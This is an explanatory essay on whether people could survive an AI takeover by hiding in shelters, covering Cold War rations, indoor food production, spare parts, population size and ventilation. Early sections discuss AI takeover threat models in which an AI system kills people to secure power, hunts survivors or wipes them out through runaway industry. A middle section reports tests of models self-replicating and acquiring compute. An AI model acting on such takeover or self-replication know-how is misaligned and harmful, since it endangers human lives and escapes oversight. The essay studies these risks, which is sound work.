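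An AI system's motive for killing people could weaken with time. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt expects a less powerful system to kill a larger share of people, because it would have more trouble securing a takeover without doing so. Killing most people might also help a system keep power while humans still posed a slight threat. If he is right, a hunt would probably be most intense in the early years and might stop once the system no longer saw people as a threat. People in hiding would then have a reason to wait, though they could not reliably tell when the hunt had stopped.

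Cost might not protect them for long. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land. A system that examined 1,000 of them a day would need about 400 years to cover everything, and one that examined 100,000 a day would need about four. A patient system could choose the slower search, and could repeat it. The cost would also shrink relative to what the system owned. Suppose a search took 1 per cent of its output in the first year, and its output doubled every year. Ten years later the same search would take about a thousandth of 1 per cent. (Whether it found anything would depend on the shelter's signature, meaning the heat, exhaust air and other traces that it gave off.)

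A system with enough resources could therefore keep looking for survivors even if finding them were a very low priority. Survivors' best hope of being spared is that sparing them would also take few of its resources.

### Dying from side effects

AISafety.info's main argument against survival is that an AI system could kill everyone as a side effect of expanding its industry. Many forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left, doubted that AI could kill enough people to reach that threshold, because large populations already live in remote and harsh places. The website answers that a superintelligence in uncontested control could expand its industry exponentially, with a much shorter doubling time than people are used to. It might cover the land with power plants and factories, scorch it with waste heat or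 take the planet apart for raw materials. People in remote places would die even if the system took no account of them.

Much depends on how fast energy use grows. People now use about 20 terawatts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. Spread over the Earth's surface, this is only about 0.04 watts per square metre. As a rule of thumb, each additional watt per square metre eventually warms the surface by about 0.8 °C. Ten degrees of warming would therefore take roughly 12.5 watts per square metre, or about 6,400 terawatts, which is 320 times what people use today.

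Energy use would take about 290 years to reach that level if it grew by 2 per cent a year, but only a little over eight if it doubled every year. After another four doublings, the waste heat would approach the amount of sunlight that the whole Earth absorbs. This assumes that the energy comes from nuclear power or from sunlight collected in space, because solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. The oceans would delay the warming, and no large economy has ever doubled every year. But the calculation suggests that someone stocking a shelter could not tell whether people would have centuries or about a decade.

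Solar panels would also be a threat, because they would compete with crops for land. *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that a system could burn living things for fuel too. The essay gives an estimate, made from memory, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. If that is right, panels that captured all the sunlight would collect the same energy in ten days, so the system would gain more from covering the land permanently than from burning what grew there, though survivors would lose their farmland in both cases.

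Greenblatt agrees that industrial growth would kill everyone if the system had full power and no motive to keep people alive. But he expects survivors, because he thinks sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the system could eventually reach. A very slight preference for human survival might be enough. The system might acquire this preference in training, or it might keep people alive as part of a bargain with someone else who cared about them, such as aliens it met later.

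Greenblatt puts the chance that the system has at least a slight motive to spare people at about 85 per cent. If it does, he sees about a 20 per cent chance that the motive would not be enough. The system might be so impatient that even a month's delay mattered to it, or several AI systems might be racing one another and unable to agree to slow down. The system might also never get around to sparing people, as human organisations often fail to do things that are easy but very low priorities. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70 per cent chance that a slight motive exists and is enough. After allowing for stronger motives, and for systems with no wish to expand quickly, he estimates a 25 per cent chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

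He then adds deaths from the takeover itself and the small chance that a system would actively want people dead. Overall, he guesses that about half of the people alive would die on average, with about a 25 per cent chance of extinction within 300 years. A reply to *But why would the AI kill us?* puts the chance that a takeover kills billions closer to 50 per cent than to 99 per cent.

Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, and his numbers depend heavily on his 85 per cent estimate of the chance that an AI would care at least a little. A reader who commented on the notes put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Using 12.5 per cent instead of 85 lowers the chance that a slight motive saves people from about 70 per cent to about 10. No experiment can yet settle which estimate is closer, because nobody has built such a system and examined its motives.

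An AI system could also spare people without leaving them alone. Greenblatt says that a system with only a slight motive to keep humans alive might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping them in a shelter, since this would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth. The people it knew about would then have a chance of living, but those who had hidden successfully might die with everything else on the surface. Hiding protects people from a system that would kill them, but they could die because they hid if the system would have saved them. They would have to decide whether to hide without knowing which kind of system it was.

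This choice is harder because the dangers change over time. If Greenblatt is right that a secure system has less reason to kill people, the danger of being hunted may fall over the years. The danger from industrial growth, however, rises. People might have a period in between when they could live outdoors fairly safely, but if growth were fast enough, that period might never come.

### Could it keep running without people?

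Today's AI systems run on machines that people build, power and repair. If a takeover killed those people before robots could replace them, the system would start to decay. Suppose a tenth of its remaining computers failed each year and it could not replace them. Half would be gone after about six and a half years, and 99 per cent after 44. The system could fail much sooner, because working computers still need electricity. It could also last longer by keeping spare machines switched off, taking parts from broken ones and forcing some people to keep working.

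This decline resembles the decay of fallout, but people in a shelter could not use it to plan when to leave. They could measure radiation with a meter, but they would have no similar way to count the machines still running in other countries. The system might also reverse its decline by learning to make its own parts.

A system that understood its dependence on human workers would have good reason to keep them alive. In the early years, it would therefore be more likely to rule people than to try to kill them all. This dependence would also give people some bargaining power until robots could do the same work.

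Most of the experimental evidence is about the narrower question of whether AI models can copy software onto other computers and keep it running there. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, introduced a set of tests called RepliBench. The tests cover obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), setting up a copy and keeping it running for long periods. The researchers found that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication, but could do many of the separate steps and were improving rapidly.

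The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks progress on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60 per cent. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to set up copies of themselves and keep access to the machines. Those two skills would matter more for lasting control.

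These scores overstate what the models could do in the real world. The tasks were simplified, and the UK AI Security Institute ran them in a closed environment, simulating services such as payment processors where it could. Outside a test, a model would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If each of four steps worked 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would work about 13 per cent of the time. The institute says that a model that cannot do all the tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but a model that can do them all might still fail. In its tests of models released up to October 2025, it found no evidence that any had tried to replicate spontaneously.

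Other tests have found that models can copy software in controlled settings. In *SOCK* (2025), eight models attempted replication tasks from a command line and succeeded in 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), five of nine leading models wrote a program that could copy itself and whose copies could do the same, but none of the smaller models run on the researchers' own computers did. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) found that the success rate for setting up a working copy of an AI model on another machine rose from 6 to 81 per cent between two models released nine months apart. However, the targets were easy, undefended test servers, and the test involved no physical upkeep.

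An AI system with copies in a thousand data centres would be very hard to delete, but every copy would still need electricity, cooling and spare parts. Making more copies would not help if the power grids failed. None of these tests required a model to run a power station, mine copper or make a chip, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that an AI system could last ten years without people.

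Robots that could repair power lines and build more robots, along with the mines and factories that supply them, would be much stronger evidence that an AI could keep physical control. The RAND team thought that an AI would need either human help or generally capable robots to act in the physical world. Progress in copying software could therefore bring contested control closer without bringing lasting physical control much closer. People might face AI systems that they could not fully remove but still depended on human workers to keep the power running.

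### Bunkers and conflict between people

In a crisis exercise at RAND, participants had to advise the US President after a cyberattack. One week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure and undermining economies, militaries and society for unknown reasons. The US still had a president, and presumably an army and some working power stations. People at home would have had to worry about blackouts, shortages and perhaps a war started by mistake. Ordinary emergency supplies would help in that situation, as would a fallout shelter if the war turned nuclear.

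Outside help makes a short stay in a shelter worthwhile. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes four ways humanity could survive into the far future. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If AI did become extremely powerful, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable systems with destructive goals. Hiding is not one of the four, but shelters could help with the last by keeping people alive while others shut the dangerous systems down, much as Cold War planners expected shelters to keep people alive until local government could take over.

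A bunker reportedly proposed at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, also had more to do with other people than with a hostile machine. In 2023 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told his team, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can think and reason at least as well as a human. Sutskever reportedly added that entering the bunker would be optional. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) takes the story from excerpts of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which draws on interviews with some 90 current and former employees.

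Sutskever's stated reason for the bunker, according to this account, was that governments around the world would want such a powerful technology badly enough to endanger its creators. A researcher who was present told Hao that Sutskever was one of a group who believed AGI would bring about "a rapture". This might suggest that he had something stranger in mind than a struggle between governments, but it does not show that he meant the bunker as protection from the AI. Neither Sutskever nor OpenAI responded to a request for comment from Fortune, which published the article.

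Protecting researchers in such a bunker would be much easier than hiding people from an AI system in control. Governments that wanted the technology would have a reason to keep the researchers alive, and the bunker would only have to protect them until friendly forces arrived or the dispute ended. If an AI system had taken control, there might be no friendly forces left. The bunker would also be a poor hiding place, because Sutskever had told his whole team about it.

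## Food, water, spare parts and people for a stay with no end date

The US government stocked public fallout shelters with 10,000 calories of food per person to last two weeks, less than a normal diet provides in five days. People hiding from an AI system that kept control might have to live on their supplies for decades, with no shops, farms or relief convoys to resupply them. They could store a lot of food, because dry grain is compact and cheap. Machines, medicines and skills are much harder to store. A group that hid for more than about 30 years would also have to raise children to replace itself.

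### Why 700 calories a day was enough

The crackers, biscuits and hard sweets in the ration came to about 700 calories a day. The Office of Civil Defense told shelter managers that healthy people could survive the stay without food. It still wanted everyone to eat, because people would need strength for recovery work, some old and sick people might die without food, and a manager who could not feed people might lose control of them. Kearny also thought most people could go without food for two or three weeks.

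A person who uses 2,100 calories a day and eats 700 is short by 1,400 a day, or 19,600 over two weeks. Body fat would cover the shortfall, which equals the energy in about 2.5 kg of fat.

People can't live off a reserve of water in the same way. The standard was one quart a day, a little under a litre, and the Office of Civil Defense thought people could survive on this only if the shelter stayed at roughly 20 to 22 °C and they kept fairly still, avoided salty food and had no burns or diarrhoea. Without water, a large share of the people in the shelter would die within four or five days.

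Water was short, and kidneys need water to get rid of the waste from protein, so the ration was mostly carbohydrate. Newlin and Hayes (1966), in *Further Studies on the Development of a Nutritionally Adequate Fallout Shelter Ration*, compared the expert advice behind it. Recommendations ranged from a minimum of 900 calories a day to 2,000, and from a minimum of 0.8 litres of water to 3 litres. *Foods for Fallout Shelters. 1. The Problem* favoured about 2,000 calories, almost three times what the government stored.

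*Nutrition of 96 Naval Recruits During a Shelter Habitability Study* found survival crackers adequate for healthy young men in a two-week trial, but the men also had jam, soup and peanut butter. According to Newlin and Hayes, people who had only the standard ration often found it unacceptable in less than two weeks, and its sweets broke into sharp pieces that could cut the mouth.

### From two weeks to 30 years

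At 2,100 calories a day, one person needs 766,500 calories a year, or about 77 of the two-week rations. A year has 26 two-week periods, but feeding someone for a year takes about three times that many rations because each supplied only a third of a normal diet.

On the smaller ration of 700 calories a day, most people would probably die within months. In the Minnesota Starvation Experiment of 1944–45, 36 young men ate more than twice as much, about 1,600 calories a day, for 24 weeks. They lost about a quarter of their body weight and became weak, depressed and preoccupied with food.

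In its civil defence plan, the City of St. Paul (1962) assumed that a pound of crackers provides about 2,000 calories. At that rate, one person would eat 174 kg a year, and 100 people would eat about 520 tonnes in 30 years. (Newlin and Hayes give a slightly lower energy content, which would raise the total to about 560 tonnes.) 520 tonnes of wheat would fill a room three metres high and 15 metres square. A large trailer truck carries about 18 tonnes, so delivering the wheat would take 29 truckloads.

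Crackers alone would make people ill long before the 30 years were over. Newlin and Hayes found no vitamin A in the ration and almost no vitamin C. Someone eating 2,100 calories of it a day would get a little over 1 mg of vitamin C, but Kearny says preventing scurvy takes 10 mg. The first signs, swollen and bleeding gums, appear after four to six weeks without the vitamin. Adults have enough vitamin A in their livers for several months and enough vitamin B12 for two to four years. People underground would also lack the sunlight their skin needs to make vitamin D.

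Kearny's ration for long storage is wheat, beans, milk powder, vegetable oil, sugar and salt, with a daily multivitamin pill. It supplies about 2,600 calories and weighs 748 g a day, so 100 people would need about 820 tonnes for 30 years. To prevent scurvy, Kearny calls 25 mg of vitamin C a day ample, and at that dose the whole group would use only 27 kg of the pure vitamin over the same period. They could also sprout about 30 g of dry beans or wheat per person for two days, which yields 10 to 15 mg, but only while the seeds were young enough to sprout.

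Water is a larger problem than food. A quart a day for 100 people over 30 years comes to about a million litres, twice the weight of the crackers. Aid agencies plan on at least 15 litres a person a day for drinking, cooking and washing, which would be more than 16 million litres over the same period. A long-stay shelter would need a well or a way to recycle water. Pumping 1,500 litres a day from a depth of 100 metres takes only about one kilowatt-hour, but the pump has to work every day.

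### How long stores keep

American officials were confident that the crackers would last. One told Congress in 1962 that bulgur, the wheat in some of them, had stayed edible for 3,000 years in an Egyptian pyramid (Pruitt, 2020, *At Cold War Nuclear Fallout Shelters, These Foods Were Stocked for Survival*). In 2006, workers found more than 350,000 survival crackers inside the Brooklyn Bridge. The city's transport commissioner tried one and said it tasted like cardboard, with a "nasty backbite" that lasted for hours.

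An earlier, more careful test found problems after five years. Cecil (1968), in *Storage Stability of Civil Defense Shelter Rations*, kept crackers, biscuits, wafers and sweets at temperatures from about −18 to 38 °C. At the latest inspection, 16 per cent of the cans leaked and another 22 per cent were suspect. Cecil expected the remaining stock to nearly run out or fall below acceptable quality during 1969. The cans caused some of these problems, and plainer foods can last much longer. Researchers at Brigham Young University found that wheat, white rice and sugar could stay edible for 30 years or more in airtight containers in a cool, dry place. Milk powder lasts about 20 years, but vegetable oil usually goes rancid within a few years.

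The usual remedy is to eat the oldest food and replace it. *Foods for Fallout Shelters* considered storing supplies in the shelters and then passing them on to ordinary consumers. A group in hiding can still eat the oldest food first, but it cannot buy replacements. After 30 years, even the wheat would be near the end of its known storage life.

The shelf life of medicines varies even more. When the US Food and Drug Administration retested stockpiled drugs for the military, it found that 88 per cent of batches could stay in use for at least a year after their expiry date, and the average extension was about five and a half years. Some tablets last for decades. Insulin usually keeps for only two or three years, even in a refrigerator, so a person with type 1 diabetes could not survive a long stay unless the group could make more.

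### Shelters stocked for months or years

Several Cold War governments built bunkers meant for longer stays than the American public shelters. Britain's Burlington bunker, in a former quarry in Wiltshire, and Canada's Diefenbunker, near Ottawa, were built to house each country's central government. The United States hid a bunker for Congress beneath the Greenbrier, a hotel in West Virginia. Private companies later sold places in shelters with supplies for a year or more.

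| Shelter | Places | Planned stay | What would end the stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diefenbunker | 535 | 30 days | Fallout decays and officials return to the surface |
| Greenbrier | About 1,100 | 60 days to six months, depending on the account | Fallout decays and Congress can meet elsewhere |
| Burlington | About 4,000 | Three months | Fallout decays and ministers take over again from regional governments |
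| Swiss communal shelters | Most of the population | Four and a half months | Fallout decays and normal supplies resume |
| Vivos (private) | 1,000 per site | One year | The surface is safe and survivors can repopulate it |
| Radius (private) | 8 to 200 | Six months to five years | The war or other disaster is over |

The Swiss and private figures come from Beckstead, who took the Radius ones from the company's description of its products. A seller has reason to be optimistic, and no group is known to have lived in one of these shelters for five years. Owners may also plan for some needs better than others. Ark Two, a private Canadian shelter made from 42 buried school buses, had room for up to 500 people but only three months of diesel.

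A small group could make a large shelter's food last much longer. Burlington's three-month food supply for 4,000 people would feed 100 people for almost ten years, and so would a one-year supply for 1,000 people at a Vivos site. The Diefenbunker's food would last 100 people about five months. None of these stocks would last 100 people 30 years, even if the food didn't spoil.

Like these shelters, a nuclear submarine relies on the outside world. It can make its own air and fresh water, so food usually limits how long it can stay at sea before returning to port to restock. If an AI system controlled the ports and the farms, carrying more food would only delay when the crew ran out.

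### Growing food under lamps

A group that expected to hide for more than a generation would have to produce its own food. Fields need little machinery, but they are visible from aircraft and satellites, and the AI system's industry might take over the land. Crops can also grow underground under lamps, but the lamps need a great deal of electricity.

A diet of 2,100 calories a day is a steady energy flow of about 102 watts. Only a small part of the electricity that goes into the lamps ends up in food. Good LED lamps turn about 60 per cent of it into light that plants can use. Leaves might catch 90 per cent of that light and turn 5 per cent of what they catch into plant matter, about half of which people can eat:

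0.6 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0135, or about 1.4 per cent

Growing one person's food under lamps takes about 7.5 kilowatts of electricity, day and night, if the person needs 102 watts of food energy and 1.35 per cent of the electricity ends up as food. At efficiencies of 1 to 2 per cent, the range is 5 to 10 kilowatts. An average American household uses about 1.2 kilowatts, so feeding one person this way takes as much electricity as about six households use. A shelter for 100 people would need 750 kilowatts for the lamps alone, and nearly all of it would turn into heat.

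Floor space for growing food is easier to find than electricity. *Wheat yield potential in controlled-environment vertical farms* (Asseng, Guarin and colleagues, 2020) estimated that ten stacked layers of wheat on one hectare could yield at least 700 tonnes a year. At that yield, each person would need about 32 square metres of growing area, which could be spread over several layers. The researchers doubted that such farms could compete with ordinary ones at current prices, mainly because of the cost of energy. People in hiding would care less about the price, but they would still need the electricity.

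A diesel generator would burn about 15 tonnes of fuel to run the lamps needed to grow one person's food for a year, and that food would weigh less than 200 kg. Filling the same space with wheat instead of diesel would provide far more food. Growing food under lamps makes sense only with a power source that lasts longer than stored food keeps.

### Food from bacteria

Some bacteria can grow in a tank without light. They get energy from hydrogen, which can be made by passing electricity through water, and carbon from carbon dioxide. They also need ammonia and minerals. People can dry the bacteria into a protein-rich powder. In 2024 a Finnish company, Solar Foods, opened a factory with a planned capacity of about 160 tonnes of this powder a year.

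Growing hydrogen-oxidizing bacteria for food uses much less electricity than growing crops. Alvarado, García Martínez and colleagues (2021), in *Food in space from hydrogen-oxidizing bacteria*, calculated that on a space mission the bacteria would store 18 per cent of the electrical energy in biomass, compared with 4 per cent for microscopic algae under lamps. If people could digest all that energy, producing 2,100 calories a day would take a constant supply of about 0.6 kilowatts with bacteria and 2.5 with algae.

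But nobody could live on the powder alone. It contains too much protein and too little carbohydrate, and bacteria are rich in nucleic acids, which the body turns into uric acid. Too much uric acid can cause gout and kidney stones. If bacteria supplied a quarter of the calories and lamp-grown crops the rest, each person would still need nearly 6 kilowatts. The bacteria would be more useful alongside stored sugar and rice, which keep for decades and provide plenty of energy but little protein.

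Other bacteria feed on methane, the main component of natural gas. Reported yields are roughly 0.5 to 0.8 kg of dry bacteria per kilogram of methane. The gas would weigh more than the food it produced, so storing it to make food would be pointless. A shelter on top of its own gas well could use the method if it also had oxygen, ammonia and a working production plant.

### Spare parts

A shelter needs more machines as it moves from storing food to producing it. Stored wheat needs a dry room and a grinder, while an indoor farm needs lamps, pumps, fans, sensors and controls. An LED lamp rated for 50,000 hours and lit for 16 hours a day lasts about eight and a half years, so the group would need three replacement sets to reach 30 years.

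Random failures are harder to plan for. Suppose a pump fails once every five years on average. Over 30 years the group should expect six failures, but six spares would be enough only about 60 per cent of the time. Having 12 would raise that to 99 per cent. But if survival depended on 200 different parts, each with the same failure rate and 12 spares, the group would have only about a 17 per cent chance of never running out of any of them. With 15 spares of each, the chance would rise to 90 per cent.

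Storing three more of each part is worthwhile, but the calculation depends on knowing the failure rates. If one kind of part failed twice as often as expected, 15 spares would leave a 16 per cent chance of running out of it. Spares from a faulty batch could also fail all at once, and even sound ones can deteriorate in storage as rubber hardens, batteries die and lubricants dry out.

Space missions face the same difficulty. *An independent assessment of the technical feasibility of the Mars One mission plan* (Do, Ho and colleagues, 2014) calculated that after about 11 years, spare parts would make up 62 per cent of the mass brought from Earth to a proposed Mars settlement. The builders of a shelter would not have to pay for rockets, so they could buy more spares. Once in hiding, however, they would be as unable as the settlers to order a missing part.

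A workshop with a lathe and a stock of metal would let people make shafts, brackets and hand pumps, but not computer chips, LEDs or the membranes that purify water. It would be sensible to choose simple machines that share parts, and to live in the shelter for a few years beforehand to see what breaks while people can still order replacements.

### Skills and medical care

The shelter could also lose essential skills. A group of 100 could include a few doctors, engineers and farmers, but people die or become too ill to work. If each skill had only two experts, and each expert had a 1 per cent chance of dying in any year, the chance of losing both experts in a given skill within 30 years would be about 7 per cent. With 30 essential skills, the group would probably lose at least one skill in that time unless the experts trained others. Books and recordings would help, but they would not be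 enough to train a surgeon.

Small isolated populations may lose skills even when people try to pass them on. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in a 2004 paper that this happened in Tasmania after rising seas cut it off from Australia. Its people, who numbered a few thousand, stopped making bone tools and stopped eating most fish. Henrich reasoned that pupils usually end up less skilled than the best teacher, and that a small population produces fewer people who surpass that teacher. Other anthropologists dispute this and suggest that the Tasmanians gave up tools they no longer needed. A shelter would have written instructions, which the Tasmanians lacked, but it would also depend on much more complicated technology.

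Ordinary illness alone would give the doctors plenty of work. About one person in 1,000 gets appendicitis each year, so 100 people would have about three cases in 30 years, and some of those patients would probably die without surgery or antibiotics. Before modern medicine, roughly one birth in 100 killed the mother. Isolation would protect the group from most new infections, but not from cancer, bad teeth or workshop accidents.

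### Refuges for 100 people

Beckstead takes three papers as typical of proposals for refuges. In one of them, *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson suggested giving a small group enough resources to get through a disaster, the social collapse and the transition to a new society. Because he doubted that the survivors could restart an industrial economy straight away, he thought a refuge might do better with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers who already knew how to live without industry. He suggested rotating them in and out to keep their skills fresh.

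In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), Jason Matheny proposed a remote, self-sufficient and permanently occupied refuge, so that nobody would have to reach it after a disaster began. He cited Hanson's view that a refuge for as few as 100 people would significantly improve humanity's chances. Karim Jebari, in *Existential Risks* (2014), compared refuges to the safety barriers that engineers use to contain failures they cannot foresee. His refuges would be underground, self-sufficient and always occupied, with enough people to continue the species.

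Permanent occupation would solve some of the problems with spare parts and skills, because the residents would find faults while they could still call for help. But Hanson, Matheny and Jebari all wanted refuges to help humanity recover from a catastrophe. Hanson's farmers would eventually have to go outside to farm. If an AI system still controlled the surface, the farmers' skills would be of little use until they could leave, and Matheny's and Jebari's refuges would have to remain self-sufficient for as long as the system lasted.

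Matheny supported the figure of 100 with genetic studies suggesting that fewer than 100 founders first populated the Americas and Polynesia. The founding groups were larger than this suggests. The Polynesian study estimated that 50 to 100 women founded the Māori population of New Zealand, and there must have been men as well. The American study estimated the effective population size, which is the number of breeding individuals an idealised population would need to show the same genetic variation. The actual number of people is usually a few times larger. Both groups also arrived in places with plenty of food and land.

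Matheny accepted that 100 people would take thousands of years to repopulate the Earth. They would need about 3,600 years to reach eight billion at a growth rate of 0.5 per cent a year, or about 900 years at 2 per cent.

### How many people are enough?

A minimum viable population is the smallest population with a good chance of surviving for a given time. Estimates depend heavily on the length of time chosen and which dangers are included.

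A long-standing rule in conservation biology is that a species needs an effective population of 50 to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep enough genetic variation to adapt over the long term. Traill, Bradshaw and Brook (2007), in *Minimum viable population size*, reviewed estimates for 212 species and found a median minimum viable population of 4,169 individuals. Critics say species and their surroundings differ too much for one number to be a useful target. Most of the species reviewed also face dangers, such as hunting and habitat loss, that would affect people in a shelter differently or not at all.

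Estimates for long space voyages are closer to the shelter's situation. Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space journey towards Proxima Centauri b*, simulated a 6,300-year voyage and found that a starting crew of 98 could succeed, with strict rules about who could have children with whom and when. Smith (2014), in *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging*, recommended at least 14,000 people, partly to allow for a disaster on the way. Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, considered labour instead of genetics. He estimated that 110 people could share the work needed to survive on Mars, though this depends on uncertain guesses about how long each task takes.

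Inbreeding builds up slowly enough for a group of 100 to ignore it at first. In each generation, a population loses a fraction of its genetic variation equal to

1 ÷ (2 × effective population)

If the 100 people have an effective population of 50, they lose 1 per cent of their genetic diversity each generation. After six or seven generations, or about 170 years, the average couple would be as closely related as first cousins. The founders could choose unrelated people, or bring frozen sperm and eggs, as Vivos planned to do. The frozen cells would need liquid nitrogen, which boils away, so the group would have to make its own.

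The number of births matters much sooner. If everyone is at least 20 on entering and nobody has a child for 30 years, the youngest woman will be 50 and the group will almost certainly die out. But children need food too. If 50 women had about two children each during the first 15 years, the group would eat about 60 per cent more over 30 years than 100 adults alone, or roughly 830 tonnes of crackers instead of 520. By then it would have twice as many people and almost no food left.

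People in a group this small also have to get along. In 1790, nine mutineers from the *Bounty* settled on Pitcairn Island in the Pacific with six Polynesian men and about a dozen women. The island was a good hiding place because it had fertile soil and British charts showed it in the wrong position. Within ten years, all but one of the men had died, most of them killed by other settlers and the rest by illness or accidents. The first ship to find the settlement arrived years later. The women and children survived, and by 1856 the population had grown to nearly 200, more than the island could comfortably feed.

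## Air, cooling and power

People in a crowded room need fresh air within hours, long before they run short of food or water. Cold War planners could provide it cheaply, because outdoor air is safe to breathe even when fallout covers the ground. People hiding from an AI system could also use outdoor air, unless something forced them to close the vents. They would then need machines to remove carbon dioxide, make oxygen and carry away heat, and power to run those machines for the whole stay.

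### Why a fallout shelter can use outside air

Fallout does not make the air itself radioactive. Its sand-like particles drop quickly out of slow-moving air, so a pump that moves air gently brings very few of them inside (Kearny, 1972, *How to Make and Use a Homemade, Large-Volume, Efficient Shelter-Ventilating Pump*).

The Office of Civil Defense therefore left filters out of its standard supplies. Some better-equipped shelters had them, but filters restrict airflow, especially as they clog. The Minnesota Department of Administration's *Fallout Shelters*, a building rule for state property that followed the federal standard, required no filters beyond those a building needed in daily use. It also did not require emergency generators, on the assumption that mains electricity would stay on.

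By 1987 Kearny had become more worried about very fine particles, because Soviet missiles now carried smaller warheads. The clouds from these warheads would stay low enough for rain or snow to bring down fresh fallout hundreds of miles downwind. He advised people to fit dust filters where they could, but still thought getting enough air mattered more than filtering it.

### Air for breathing and air for cooling

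American standards required at least 10 square feet of floor and 65 cubic feet of space (about 1.8 cubic metres) per person. A shelter filled to that limit needed at least 3 cubic feet (about 85 litres) of fresh air per person per minute, enough to replace the air in the room every 22 minutes.

A resting person breathes out about 20 litres of carbon dioxide an hour. Three cubic feet a minute brings in about 5,100 litres of fresh air in that time, so the extra carbon dioxide settles at

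20 ÷ 5,100 = 0.4 per cent

Carbon dioxide already in the outdoor air adds another 0.04 per cent. The Office of Civil Defense expected people to feel ill when carbon dioxide reached 2 to 4 per cent or oxygen fell below 14 per cent, so the standard left a wide margin. Roomier shelters could manage with less fresh air. The Minnesota Department of Administration allowed a shelter with 500 cubic feet per person to change its air once every 1,000 minutes. At that rate, half a cubic foot per person per minute, carbon dioxide would level off at about 2.4 per cent, enough for some people to notice.

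Managers had no gas meters, so they had to watch people for symptoms of bad air. Too much carbon dioxide makes breathing deeper and quicker, then causes nausea and loss of coordination. The Office of Civil Defense advised managers that one person might faint from stress, but that they should suspect the air if several people fainted.

Fresh air also has to carry away body heat, which usually takes far more air. A resting person gives off about 100 watts of heat. If the air removed this heat only by getting warmer, 3 cubic feet a minute would have to warm by nearly 60 °C, and 40 cubic feet a minute by about 4 °C. Evaporating sweat carries off part of the heat, but 3 cubic feet a minute is still too little in warm weather.

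Baschiere, Lokmanhekim and Moy (1964), in *Analysis of Aboveground Fallout Shelter Ventilation Requirements*, calculated that a large shelter might need up to 60 cubic feet of air per person per minute in a hot summer. In some places no amount of outdoor air would be enough, and the shelter would need air conditioning. They measured comfort by effective temperature, an index that combines temperature, humidity and air movement. Most people can tolerate an effective temperature of up to about 29 °C for long periods. Above that, they begin to suffer from the heat, and some may die.

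Their calculations agreed with tests in three southern states to within a degree or two. In a shelter for 210 people in Wilmington, North Carolina, the effective temperature averaged 30 °C with 7 cubic feet of air a minute per person, although it was only 24 °C outdoors. In another test, increasing the air to 20 cubic feet a minute kept the shelter slightly cooler, at 29 °C, even though it was 27 °C outdoors.

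Cool walls can delay overheating. One large test shelter, supplied with 3 cubic feet of air a minute per person, passed the 29 °C limit after 20 hours when it started at about 20 °C, but took more than six times as long when it started at about 13 °C. Cool ground might therefore keep a shelter below the limit for much of a two-week stay, but the walls warm up and absorb less heat the longer people remain.

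People also need more drinking water in a hot shelter. When the air is as warm as their skin, people can cool themselves only by sweating. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 680 watt-hours of heat, so a person giving off 100 watts would need to sweat about 3.5 litres a day. Kearny recommended about 4 quarts of water a day in a heatwave, four times the official ration.

### A pump made from coat hangers

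Kearny's answer was a pump that swings in a doorway like a pendulum. Its wooden frame is hinged at the top and covered with rows of plastic flaps. When someone pulls a cord, the flaps press shut against strings across the frame, and the panel pushes air into the shelter. On the return swing the flaps open, and the air keeps moving inwards by its own momentum.

The pump is made from boards, coat-hanger wire, plastic sheet, string and tape. Two adults should be able to build one 36 inches high and 29 inches wide within four hours. Kearny tested his instructions on groups of housewives and 12-year-old boys who had never heard of the device, and they all built working pumps.

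A pump of this size moves at least 1,000 cubic feet of air a minute. That is enough for more than 300 people in cold weather, but only 25 in hot weather, when Kearny recommended 40 cubic feet a minute per person. A model twice as high moves 4,000 to 5,000 cubic feet a minute. The government had its own ventilator, driven by pedals. Kearny later promoted an even simpler hand fan, made from sticks and a piece of bedsheet, that could keep up to nine people alive in extreme heat.

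Kearny thought officials on both sides of the Cold War cared too much about radiation and too little about heat. In 1978 he built two trench shelters to a Soviet design with narrow vents and no pump, and he reports that they soon became unbearably hot.

Few machines would suit a long stay better than his pump, because people could rebuild it from scraps and it needs no electricity. But it needs two large openings to the outdoors and, in hot weather, someone to pull the cord day and night.

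### Which dangers would close the vents

Neither fallout nor most chemical or biological weapons would force people into sealed operation, which means running a shelter with no exchange of air with the outside. FEMA's *Risk Management Series* (2020) describes safe rooms that use very efficient filters to protect people from toxic gases, vapours and fine particles. Fans keep the pressure inside slightly higher than outside, so air leaks out through cracks rather than in. These rooms draw in outdoor air the whole time, but their filters wear out, so a group sheltering from an engineered disease for ten years would need enough filters to last that long.

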